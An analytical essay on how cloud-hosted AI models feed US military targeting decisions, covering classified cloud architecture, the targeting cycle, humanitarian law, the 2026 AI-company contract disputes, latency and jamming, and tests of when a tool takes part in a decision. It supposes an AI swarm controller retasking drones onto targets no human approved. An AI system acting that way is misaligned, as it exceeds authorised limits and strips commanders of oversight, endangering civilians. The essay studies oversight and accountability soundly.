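# How Far Remote AI Tools May Take Part in Military Decisions

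## Military decisions and the AI models that feed them from distant data centres

Military commanders and their staffs decide what their forces will do, from the aims of a campaign down to a single strike. Much of this work involves handling information, such as reading reports, comparing options and checking that a building is what an analyst believes it to be. Armed forces have used computers for parts of it for decades. More recently, some of them, including those of the United States, have added large AI models, which can summarise documents, answer questions and draft plans. The biggest of these models need more computing power than a field headquarters or a drone can carry, so they run in data centres. A remote model is an AI model that runs in a data centre and that people or machines reach over a network.

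An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to give military personnel information, predictions, options or recommendations, and it may include a remote model. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts such systems by what they produce into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive, though one product can be all three. For an enemy fuel depot, a descriptive system gathers and displays what sensors and reports have recorded about it. A predictive system estimates from past patterns when the depot will next receive a delivery. A prescriptive system recommends an action, such as striking before that delivery with a particular weapon.

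Older decision-support software follows fixed rules. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer to the same input, and anyone can check the formula. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from data, and the path from input to output is often hard to trace. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in some cases the software may weaken it.

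In military planning, a "course of action" is one complete option for carrying out a mission. To cut off an armoured division's fuel, a commander might bomb its depots, block the roads that lead from them, or seize the port where the fuel arrives. The staff works out and compares the options before the commander chooses. Nadibaidze and colleagues list the analysis of courses of action among the strategic uses of AI, along with simulation and early warning. Lower down the chain of command, AI systems can detect and rank targets or suggest a weapon in real time. Most of the uses known in September 2024 were at this lower level.

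None of this makes a decision-support system an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A decision-support system produces information, and a person, at least in theory, decides what to do with it. Forces may well use the two together.

### The path of a request

Cloud computing runs in data centres, while edge computing runs on the device in the field, such as a drone. If the connection fails, a drone that carries its own model can keep operating, but the user of a cloud model gets no answer.

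In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, inside Palantir's data-analysis software on Amazon's cloud. This arrangement shows the layers of a cloud system. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had since ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems. A request to another company's model would still pass through much the same layers.

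Suppose an intelligence officer wants to know what the past month's reports contain about the fuel depot. The officer types the question into a program on a workstation connected to SIPRNet, which the Defense Department's *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists as the Secret data service of the department's own network. The military controls the workstation and the network, but the program comes from a software company, in this case Palantir. Such software typically checks which documents the officer may see, collects the relevant ones and sends them on with the question, so it shapes the model's input before the model runs.

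The request then travels to a data centre that the Pentagon has cleared for Impact Level 6, its category for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, the rules require dedicated equipment, physically separate from that of customers outside the federal government, in a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet. Microsoft offers its Impact Level 6 service from three regions more than 500 miles apart, and cleared US citizens operate it. In the Claude arrangement, Amazon supplied the cloud and Palantir held the accredited environment within it. A model can therefore be far from the officer and still be inside the military's classified network.

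The model in the data centre turns the question and the documents into an answer. This model may differ from the public version. For example, Anthropic built separate Claude Gov models for national security customers. The supplier may also use a safety stack, a set of technical safeguards such as training the model to refuse certain requests and running classifiers that screen its use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company keeps full control of its safety stack. The answer returns to the officer's screen by the same route. The officer may copy it into a report, or the software may pass it to another program.

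The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the Pentagon's cloud security rules, decides whether a cloud is secure enough for this traffic. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) separates the duties of the cloud company from those of the "mission owner", the military organisation that places its work in the cloud. The company needs a provisional authorisation from DISA. The mission owner needs a further approval to connect its system to SIPRNet, under a rule in STIG Viewer's *For Impact Level 6, the Mission Owner must process connection approval* (2025). Both approvals cover the security of data and equipment, but not whether a model's answer about a fuel depot is right.

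Public documentation ends at the Secret level. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 release from the War Department (the administration's preferred name for the Defense Department), announced that eight companies would deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DISA's guide stops at Level 6 and leaves work above Secret to other policies.

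### The targeting cycle

A targeting cycle runs from a commander's aims through finding, checking and approving targets to striking them and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the American version in six phases, which may overlap. It defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines targets more broadly, naming persons and groups of people as well as areas, structures and objects. The United States has entered a reservation to this definition.

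In phase one, the commander states objectives and priorities, and decides who may validate targets and approve the target list. One objective might be to halt an enemy armoured division within a week.

Phase two is target development. Analysts study the adversary as a set of systems, such as its fuel supply, and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. When they identify the depot as a possible target, they open an electronic folder on it and put it forward for further work. If the folder meets the required standard, the depot joins a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies may then vet it, checking that the depot is what the analysts think it is. The doctrine makes vetting optional and reserves it for targets that carry a high risk of error or may have both civilian and military uses. A board or similar body then validates the target, confirming that it fits the commander's guidance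 and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how troops may use force.

A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if limits apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list. The commanders of the air, land and sea components then nominate validated targets for attack during a set period, and the staff merges their nominations into a draft list ranked by priority. American doctrine uses "nomination" both for an analyst's first proposal of the depot as a target and for a component's later request to attack it, and both come before anyone has approved an attack.

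In phase three, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the effects, including the likely harm to civilians and their property. Where a strike could kill or injure civilians, the doctrine does not allow the decision to rest on a numerical estimate alone. Strikes that exceed a threshold of expected harm go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. In phase four, the commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list, and planners assign forces and issue orders. In phase five, units plan and carry out their missions. Phase six covers damage assessment and any recommendation to attack again.

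For targets that appear too late for this routine, the doctrine provides dynamic targeting, normally within the current 24 hours. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The first three steps use sensors to detect a possible target, identify and locate it, and follow it. In the "target" step, staff validate the target, check the restrictions, estimate civilian harm and obtain approval. The "engage" step begins only after approval, with an order to the aircraft or unit that will strike. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the approval process can be much shorter.

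Most of this work is reading, comparing and checking. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate from the researcher Merel Ekelhof that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. A tool that sorts documents can therefore be useful at nearly every stage, including those well before anyone handles a weapon.

### Four decisions, and the people who make them

The cycle keeps apart four decisions that public debate often runs together.

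| Decision | What it settles | Who normally makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a campaign | The aims, the priorities and the course of action | The joint force commander, under guidance from political leaders |
| Nominating a target | Whether a person, object or place goes forward for possible attack | Analysts at first, then component commanders and agencies |
| Approving an attack | Whether forces may strike this target, and within what limits | The commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the authority |
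| Releasing a weapon | Whether to fire now, given what is visible now | The crew or unit that carries out the order |

The answers can differ for the same depot. A component may nominate it, but the commander may leave it off the list. Or the commander may approve it on Monday, and a pilot may hold fire on Tuesday after seeing civilian lorries queuing at the gate.

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. An air-defence battery that waits for an operator's command before each launch has a human in the loop; if it fires by itself unless the operator stops it, the human is on the loop. Either phrase must be tied to a specific decision, because an officer may have to approve every strike and yet have no part in choosing which of a thousand reports the software put at the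 top of the screen. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that having a person in or on the loop does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies whatever tools a force uses. *Frequently asked questions*, a page on military AI from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), names three of the law's principles, and each requires something different of the people who plan and approve the strike on the depot.

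The principle of distinction requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, such as a depot that fuels tanks, and never at civilians or civilian objects, such as a filling station that serves only a village. The premises of technology suppliers are ordinarily civilian, but the ICRC warns that they can become a lawful target if they contribute effectively to military action and destroying them would bring a definite military advantage.

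Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. No formula converts one into the other, so although the estimate from phase three helps, the commander still has to weigh the probable deaths against the value of stopping the tanks.

Precautions are the practical steps that allow attackers to meet their other duties. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty lasts until the weapon strikes, so a check made when the depot was first added to a target list is not enough.

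### Why the question became public in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who should set the limits on military use of Claude, and CBS News reported that US forces were probably using AI tools in their campaign against Iran. On 28 February OpenAI published parts of its agreement with the Pentagon and said that running its models only in the cloud, and not on edge devices, was a safeguard against their use in autonomous weapons. The eight agreements for classified networks followed in May. By July the Office of Senator Warren (2026) was pressing the Pentagon in a letter about possible misuse and about how little it had told Congress and the public about its use of the tools.

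The War Department expects these AI tools to "augment warfighter decision-making", and Anthropic and Palantir promised that officials would be better informed and keep "their decision-making authorities". Neither phrase specifies what the model does at each step or which parts of a decision it may settle. The model might summarise reports on a depot, propose the depot as a target, rank it above a bridge, estimate the civilian deaths or recommend the strike, and an officer could hold the formal authority in each case.

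## Whether distance from the weapon keeps a model out of the decision

On Friday 27 February 2026 talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement of its own. The company had to explain why its models would not end up running weapons that kill without human control, and part of the explanation was where the models would be. Powering a fully autonomous weapon "would require edge deployment", OpenAI wrote the next day, and the contract covered only the cloud. Set out in steps, the argument is:

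1. A fully autonomous weapon needs its AI model on board.
2. Under the contract, OpenAI's models stay in the cloud.
3. OpenAI's models therefore cannot power a fully autonomous weapon.

Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains the reasoning behind the claim that the model must be on board. A weapon in battle has to decide in real time, and one that relied on a data centre would stop working once an enemy cut the connection. Besides the model's location, OpenAI cited its safety stack, the wording of the contract, existing law and the involvement of its own cleared staff as safeguards. Location seems more reliable than the others, because a drone that carries no model cannot run one, whatever its owner intends.

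The argument has some merit if the verb "power" means steering and firing the weapon. But if it also covers choosing the target, the model may not need to be anywhere near the weapon.

### Anthropic's objection

The same idea had already come up in Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reports, citing a source familiar with the talks, that under one proposal the Pentagon would promise to run the company's models only in data centres and never inside a weapon. The models might pull intelligence together before an operation, but they would make no decisions to kill. Anthropic rejected the proposal, but the talks finally failed over the analysis of bulk data about Americans.

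It reasoned that the boundary between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now belong to mesh networks, in which each machine passes messages on to its neighbours, and which can include data centres. Although designers build the drones to survive alone, the armed forces will want to keep them connected to the most powerful models, because a better connection makes a drone more capable.

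Anthropic's reason for keeping its models out of such weapons helps explain the objection. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, the company did not object in principle to autonomous weapons, but thought its models were too unreliable and feared that they would endanger civilians or friendly troops. A model that picks the wrong building does the same harm whether it runs on a server in Virginia or inside a drone. The Atlantic's source, quoted by the news site Hvylya, called the server's location "a distinction without much difference" if the AI is making battlefield decisions.

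Field (2026), in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* in The Verge, also cited an unnamed source who knew about the negotiations. The source argued that even if a local machine carries out most decisions to kill, most of the decisions leading up to them involve powerful algorithms running in the cloud. That fits Merel Ekelhof's estimate that intelligence personnel do most of the work of targeting, though it does not show how much of that work runs in data centres.

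These reports provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. Transformer, The Decoder and Hvylya all draw on The Atlantic, and Transformer also draws on Field, so the inside story comes from at most two unnamed sources. The technical claims do not depend on those sources, and public documents are enough to test them fairly.

### Autonomy without a model on board

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines a weapon as autonomous if no operator, meaning a person, has to intervene after activation, wherever the computer is. Suppose a drone receives its targets over a radio link from a model in Virginia and attacks them without anyone choosing or approving them. A lawyer might dispute whether the data centre is part of the "weapon system", but no operator has intervened after activation.

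A weapon can be autonomous with its large AI model far away, or with no large model at all. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun designed in the 1980s to defend American warships against missiles. It can operate with full autonomy and did not need a large AI model to do so.

OpenAI could reply that "fully autonomous" means a weapon that keeps fighting with no outside connection. Its claim that the model must be on board would then be true by definition, but it would not cover connected drones. There is also no settled definition for OpenAI to appeal to. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap exposed by the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

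### What the delay prevents

Signals take time to travel, and large models take time to compute an answer. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away takes about a tenth of a second.

A drone in the field has no fibre connection and may have to use a satellite. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, and the signal travels up and down once for the request and once for the reply. That is about 144,000 kilometres, which takes roughly half a second at 300,000 kilometres a second. Satellites in low orbit cut the delay to a small fraction of that.

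The model then has to process the drone's images and produce an answer, a step called inference. In this example, inference takes 2.4 seconds and the target is a lorry moving at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour).

| Source of delay | Time | Distance the lorry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre, there and back | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Geostationary satellite, there and back | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Inference | 2.4 s | 48 m |
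| Total | 3.0 s | 60 m |

When the answer arrives, the lorry is 60 metres from where the camera saw it, and a drone aimed at the old position would miss. Software can predict where the lorry will be, but if the driver brakes at 5 metres per second squared just after the camera takes its picture, the lorry covers only 37.5 metres and the prediction is 22.5 metres out. A tracker on the drone that corrects its aim 30 times a second avoids most of this error, since the lorry moves only 67 centimetres between corrections.

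So a remote model of this kind is badly suited to final guidance, but most of the lag comes from computing rather than distance. The lorry would still travel 48 metres while the model worked even if the data centre were next door, and running the same slow model on the drone would not help either. A faster model would reduce the lag at any distance.

Choosing a target can take much longer than hitting it. Suppose a drone circles above a road for 20 minutes while a remote model compares 40 vehicles and picks out the one that carries fuel. A three-second delay is a quarter of one per cent of that time. The model's answer also identifies a vehicle ("the third lorry in the column") rather than a spot on the map, so it remains usable while the lorry moves, as long as the drone's onboard tracker has not lost it. A fuel depot does not move, so even an hour's delay would not spoil the aim, but somebody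 would have to check again in case civilians had arrived.

### Jamming, and designs that divide the work

An enemy can also break the connection. The directive lists jamming, communications degradation, spoofing and cyber-attack among the possible causes of failure. A drone that needed a data centre for every correction would be useless once a jammer blocked its radio, and this is the strongest point in OpenAI's case. A force that expects jamming will want a weapon that can finish an attack by itself.

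A mesh network helps somewhat, because a drone that has lost its own connection may still reach the data centre through a neighbour. A weapon can also be useful even if it is vulnerable to jamming. The directive covers armed platforms that an operator controls remotely, and these need a link too.

Engineers can deal with both delay and jamming by dividing the work between the drone and the cloud. According to Transformer, drones like those already used in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. The model makes the split-second judgement of whether something is a target, and everything else happens in the cloud.

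Transformer also describes the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone operating in Ukraine. A person selects the target, and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike. In principle, a remote model could select the target instead, over the same link the person uses, without any change to the drone's own software.

The defence company Scout AI divides the work between large and small models. Sacra's *Scout AI*, a profile written for investors, describes one model of more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which can run in a secure cloud or on an isolated computer on site. Models of about 10 billion parameters run on the vehicles. At one byte per parameter, the large model would need 100 gigabytes of memory and a small one 10, which helps to explain why the vehicles use the smaller models. According to the profile, the split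 is meant to keep the vehicles working when communications are poor. The profile is good enough evidence that Scout AI is building and selling this combination of models, but weak evidence of how it would perform in war.

### How far the cloud extends

OpenAI's other premise, that its models stay in the cloud, is a commitment under one contract. It does not bind other suppliers, or OpenAI under a later agreement. It also depends on everyone knowing where the cloud ends.

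The Pentagon buys commercial cloud services through its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability programme. The defence publisher Janes reports that the programme is meant to give forces secure access to the network through tactical edge devices. The programme's manager, Alee Long, named these devices among its benefits in remarks published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026) describes a May 2026 draft for the successor contract, which plans a three-tier cloud with more support for AI and for operations at the tactical edge.

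Some cloud products can already run in the field without a link to a data centre. Google Cloud sells an appliance that does this, and the US Air Force tried it in a 2025 exercise called Mobility Guardian. Airmen used Google's generative models to transcribe, translate and summarise, and the same appliance processed air-defence data on site. Most of this was office work, and the disconnected platform was only at Impact Level 2, far below the level for Secret information.

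OpenAI ruled out edge devices, which clearly excludes a model inside a drone. A server at a forward base is harder to classify. It may be too big for a drone to carry but within short radio range of dozens of them, so the travel time in the calculation above would be close to zero. The public record here supports the view, which The Atlantic attributes to Anthropic, that cloud and edge lie on a gradient. A supplier that wants to use location as a safeguard would have to specify which machines count as cloud and who may connect a weapon to them.

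### Before launch, in flight and after the link fails

Suppose a cloud model reads a month of reports and ranks 40 fuel sites by importance, and planners program the top ten into missiles as targets. The missiles need no link once they are in the air, so delay does not matter and jamming cannot undo the choice of targets. OpenAI's conclusion is literally true here, because the model powers nothing on the missile, but the model may have done more than anything on board to determine what the missiles hit.

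The directive's two categories fit this case badly. An autonomous weapon selects its targets after activation, which these missiles do not do. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and whether an operator selected these ten depends on what the planners did with the list. They selected the sites if they examined each one, but it is much less clear that they did if they loaded the list unchanged. The distance to the data centre does not affect the answer.

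A model that gives drones new tasks in flight needs a link, but the link can be slow. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes a demonstration by Scout AI on real vehicles. The company's Fury software took an objective in ordinary language, drew up a plan and submitted it for approval. It then assigned tasks to a ground vehicle and several drones. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next actions itself, while a human operator supervised.

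An exchange with such a system can take several seconds without spoiling the result, because the vehicles steer themselves. But people approved only the original plan. If a later task adds a new target, the drones could attack it without anyone having approved it. The whole arrangement would then be an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, even though its largest model is in a data centre. This is the clearest counter-example to the claim that autonomy needs the model on board. Flaherty's account does not describe Fury attacking unapproved targets, so the demonstration is evidence only that the retasking is feasible.

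A language model can also have a much smaller part, such as turning speech into instructions for drones. Transformer mentions a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms that obey spoken commands. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a limited, voice-related role in a bid. Transformer lists Anthropic among the companies that reportedly made pitches, while Axios named xAI as the only bidder among the leading AI laboratories. A model in this role doesn't fire weapons, but it can change the target, for example if an officer asks for "the lorries behind the depot" and the drones receive "the lorries and the depot". OpenAI's contract bars its models from "independently" directing autonomous weapons in certain cases, but that wording may not cover a role like this.

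American planners expect AI's role in targeting to grow. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine that foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the report, adds that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the directive's definitions may change.

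In the remaining case, a cloud model sends a drone to destroy fuel lorries, and the radio link fails before the drone finds them. The small onboard model continues with the last instruction it received, and how much it has to decide depends on how specific that instruction was. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group" in advance, and it counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a type of tank. If an officer picked out six lorries on a screen, the officer has still chosen the targets after the link fails, but if the order was to attack any fuel lorry in the valley, the onboard model selects them.

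The US Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if the communications link was lost, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version drops this provision, but it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

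The broader rule in the new text requires a weapon to complete its attack within limits of time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, or else to stop or ask the operator for further input. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area is new and that it rules out weapons with no bounds in time or space. A drone with a dead radio cannot ask for input, so it must stop once it can no longer keep to its limits. Until then, the rule does not require it to stop merely because it has lost the link.

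### What remoteness secures

Because a remote model works over a link, someone can cut it off, and who can do so depends on the arrangement. For example, Microsoft advertises OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its Secret and Top Secret government clouds. In that arrangement, OpenAI trained the model, Microsoft runs the data centre, and the armed forces control the network that leads there. Any of the three might be able to interrupt the service, for different reasons.

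Cutting the link works well when a remote model retasks drones in flight, because the drones stop receiving new tasks. It has no effect on a target list that planners have already loaded into missiles. It can make matters worse for a drone that carries its own small model, because the last instruction remains in force and nobody can withdraw it. A supplier that discovers a serious fault an hour after launch may be able to stop the next mission but not the current one.

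Another advantage of keeping a model in a data centre is that an engineer can correct or withdraw it once for every user. Copies on hundreds of drones need updating one by one, and a drone out of contact keeps the old version. Enemy troops who recover a crashed drone also do not get the large model. But a bad update reaches everyone just as quickly. The directive requires the Pentagon to test changes to a weapon system, and to put an autonomous weapon through senior review again if its algorithms change substantially. If officials treat the remote model as separate from the weapon, a supplier could alter how targets are chosen without anyone retesting the drones that attack them.

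A data centre can also keep logs of each request and answer, which survive even if the drone is destroyed. Investigators could establish from them that the model ranked the depot above the bridge at 14:05 and that an officer clicked "approve" at 14:06, but not whether the officer looked at the evidence in between. The central log also would not contain what an onboard model did after losing contact, unless the drone came back or reported later. OpenAI claims that its cloud arrangement lets it verify that nobody crosses its red lines, but Field's source doubted that OpenAI's classifiers could confirm that a human had reviewed a strike.

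People may also supervise a weapon from a distance. Scharre explains that under the 2012 directive, a supervised autonomous weapon could defend a base or ship without special approval only if people were beside it and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, networked defence has been allowed with nobody present, provided the targets are equipment and not people. An operator who supervises over a network can intervene only while the link works. If the same link carries the model's instructions and the operator's order to stop, jamming it blocks both, and the weapon does whatever its designers chose for a lost connection, which may be to return, circle, shut down or carry on.

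## Where advice ends and taking part in a decision begins

Planners who load a model's list of ten fuel sites into missiles unchanged have the same authority as planners who examine each site first, but the two groups have done different things. Breaking the decision into parts and identifying who settles each one helps make the difference clear.

The strike on the fuel depot involves several steps. First, somebody frames the problem, perhaps as "halt the armoured division within a week". Analysts gather facts about the division and its fuel. The staff generates options, such as bombing the depots or seizing the port, and ranks them. The commander chooses one. Authorising is a separate step, because the commander may still need permission from above. Finally, a crew executes the order.

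The early parts of a decision limit the later ones. If an officer asks a model which depots to bomb, the answer will not include the port, however carefully the officer checks the depots. Developers also do some of the framing before any officer uses the system. Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), gives the example of a system that looks for threats by tracking how people walk. Its developers have to build in some assumption about what a threat looks like, and a civilian with a disability who walks differently or uses an assistive device may match it. The officer who receives the alert is likely to start from it when judging whether that person is a combatant, even though the system has not classified anyone as one.

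### A ladder from informing to acting

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI models could draft plans. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studies undersea vehicles with mechanical arms, which a person operates from a distance with a computer's help, and sets out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell the human.

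*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that can be automated: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Designers can set a different level of automation for each, so a single number cannot describe the whole system. A targeting system might automate nearly all of the acquiring and analysing but leave the launch entirely to a person. According to the same paper, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an analyst who used to read reports and now reviews a machine's summaries of them has a different job and can make different mistakes.

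For military decisions, a shorter ladder of six rungs is enough.

| Rung | What the tool does | Example | What is left for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Displays the material | Shows all 400 reports on the depot | Working out what they mean and what to do |
| Filter | Removes some of it | Shows 20 of the 400 | Judging what remains |
| Rank | Puts items in order | Lists the depot above a bridge | Choosing, with an order already suggested |
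| Recommend one option | Puts forward a single action | Proposes a strike on Tuesday night | Accepting it, rejecting it or looking for another |
| Act unless vetoed | Goes ahead after a set time | Sends the strike order in ten minutes | Stopping it in time |
| Act alone | Goes ahead at once | Sends the order and reports afterwards | Setting limits beforehand |

The rungs are ordered by how much the tool may do without a person, not by how much it influences the result. A filter can influence the result more than a ranking can. Parasuraman and his co-authors noted that highlighting or ordering information leaves the raw data in view, whereas filtering may not. An officer who distrusts a ranking can scroll to the bottom of it, but cannot scroll to a report that the software has removed. However, if the list has 400 entries and the officer has time for only the first 20, the ranking works as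 a filter.

A rung also does not describe how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow researcher Kaber, agreed that models of this kind may not match what operators do in complex systems. An officer with a tool on the "inform" rung may follow every hint in the display, while an officer whose tool recommends may treat its output as one opinion among several.

### Three tests of participation

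When Anthropic and Palantir promised that officials would keep "their decision-making authorities", they relied on what might be called the approval test, under which a tool only advises as long as a human gives the final approval. There is a good case for this test. An approval is a definite act by a named person at a recorded time, so investigators can find out who gave it. A commander can also stop an attack by refusing to approve it. And the test agrees with the legal view in the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that the duty to comply with the law falls on them and not on the system.

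But an officer might receive ten sets of coordinates from a model, with a box to tick beside each and no way to see the evidence. He could stop any of the ten attacks, but he couldn't tell from the screen whether a target was a fuel depot or a bus garage. The ICRC calls someone who launches an attack solely on a system's output a "human rubber stamp". The approval test can also err the other way, by treating a machine as the decision-maker. A bomber might have a safety device that blocks the release of a bomb below a certain height. The device gives the final approval, but nobody would say it decided to attack the target.

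Under a difference test, a tool takes part if the outcome would have been different without it. The test covers influence wherever it occurs, including in framing and filtering, which require no one's signature. That influence can also be measured, at least in an exercise, by giving two comparable teams the same reports, letting only one use the tool, and comparing their target lists.

By this test, ordinary facts would count as participation too, because they also make a difference. An accurate map can move a strike from the wrong side of a river to the right one, and a cloud forecast can postpone it by a day, but the planner who reads them still decides what to do. A tool can also settle the matter without making a difference. Suppose a model nominates a depot on Monday and an officer approves the strike without reading the target folder. Analysts working from the same reports would have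 nominated the depot on Tuesday, and the officer would have approved that too. The depot would have been struck either way, so by this test the model took no part in the decision, even though it picked the target and nobody checked it.

The answer also depends on what the staff would have used instead of the tool. Almost any software changes the result compared with no help, but it may change little compared with 40 more analysts. Scale matters too. A tool that lets a staff prepare 50 strikes a day instead of five might change the campaign without changing any of the original five strikes.

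Under an independence test, a tool only advises if the human could have reached the judgment without it and can defend the judgment on grounds other than the tool's output. The map passes this test and the ten coordinates do not, because a planner can compare the map with photographs and reports, while the officer with the coordinates has nothing else to go on. The ICRC similarly recommends that users check a system's output against all other intelligence reasonably available and never treat it as the sole basis for a legal assessment. It also recommends that developers design the interface so that users can challenge the output and understand how the inputs led to it.

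Applied strictly, though, the test is too demanding, because hardly any commander could reach a targeting judgment entirely alone. A commander who cannot read the enemy's language depends on a translator, and one who is not an engineer depends on a specialist to work out the blast radius. But a loose version is too easy to pass. A skilled analyst who approved the depot in five seconds would pass because she could have spent an hour checking it and reached the judgment herself. People are also good at finding reasons for a conclusion they have already seen. If the reports on the depot are mixed, an officer may remember the tanker lorries after reading "strike", but the school down the road after reading "do not strike".

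A combination works better than any of the three alone. A tool takes part in a decision when its output settles some part of it and no human has weighed that part on other grounds. By this test, the model took part in the Monday nomination because its output fixed the target, even though something else would have fixed it a day later. The test also covers the analyst who could have checked but did not, because being able to weigh part of a decision doesn't count as weighing it. The map remains advice because the planner weighs it against other things. Final approval then only identifies the person with the authority to stop the attack.

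Under this rule, participation comes in degrees and applies to particular parts of a decision. A translator whose work nobody checks has taken part in gathering the facts, though not in choosing the target. The same could be true of a language model that summarises intercepted messages.

### An illustration: 10,000 detections and a list of 50

In a hypothetical case, satellites and drones produce 10,000 detections of possible fuel sites, and a model cuts them to 50 for an analyst to review. The model has excluded the other 9,950 without anyone looking at them.

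Suppose 100 of the original detections were real military fuel sites and 40 of these are on the list. A careful analyst approves the 40 and rejects the other ten entries. The record looks excellent because a human examined every nomination and rejected a fifth of them, but it omits the 60 real sites that the model dropped.

Those omissions may affect civilians as well as the army. If the model learned mainly from pictures of depots in towns, the 40 sites on the list may stand next to houses, while many of the missing 60 are in open desert. Even if the analyst approved only genuine military targets, the force would then attack the ones where strikes endanger more civilians.

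Engineers who design remotely controlled machines distinguish between sharing a task with a computer, when both work on it at the same time, and trading it, when the human hands it over completely. The analyst has traded the task of excluding detections to the model and kept the task of judging the remaining 50. This gives the model great influence over the result, but it may well be a good trade. At two minutes per detection, one person would need 333 hours to look at all 10,000. In an eight-hour shift, the analyst could look at 240 chosen at random and would find an average of 2.4 real sites. With the model's help, she finds 40 in 100 minutes.

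She could recover some of the lost judgment by checking a large random sample of the exclusions. The 60 missing sites are about 0.6 per cent of the 9,950. A sample of 200 would contain 1.2 of them on average, and about 30 per cent of such samples would contain none, which might persuade her that the filter had missed nothing. A sample of 500 would reduce the chance of finding none to about 5 per cent, but she would have to check ten times as many images as were on the list she started with.

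Some filters take no judgment away from the officer. If an officer tells the software to drop every detection outside a certain valley, it may exclude thousands of items, but the officer can explain why it excluded each one. A model that drops whatever resembles past false alarms is different. The officer may know how often the model was right in tests, but that does not explain why it dropped a particular depot.

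### An illustration: a shift of 90 points

In another invented case, an officer approves 95 per cent of the strikes that a model recommends and 5 per cent of otherwise similar strikes that it does not. The recommendation shifts approval by 90 percentage points, so the model clearly takes part in the decision under the difference test.

The figures do not show that the officer has stopped thinking, because people follow good advice as well as bad. The strikes may be "otherwise similar" only in that their folders list the same type of building, the same district and the same expected harm, while the model has found tanker tracks in the images of one site and none at the other. Suppose that 95 of every 100 recommended strikes are sound, as are 5 of every 100 unrecommended ones. An officer who examines each folder thoroughly and approves only the sound strikes will approve exactly 95 per cent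 of the recommended strikes and 5 per cent of the others.

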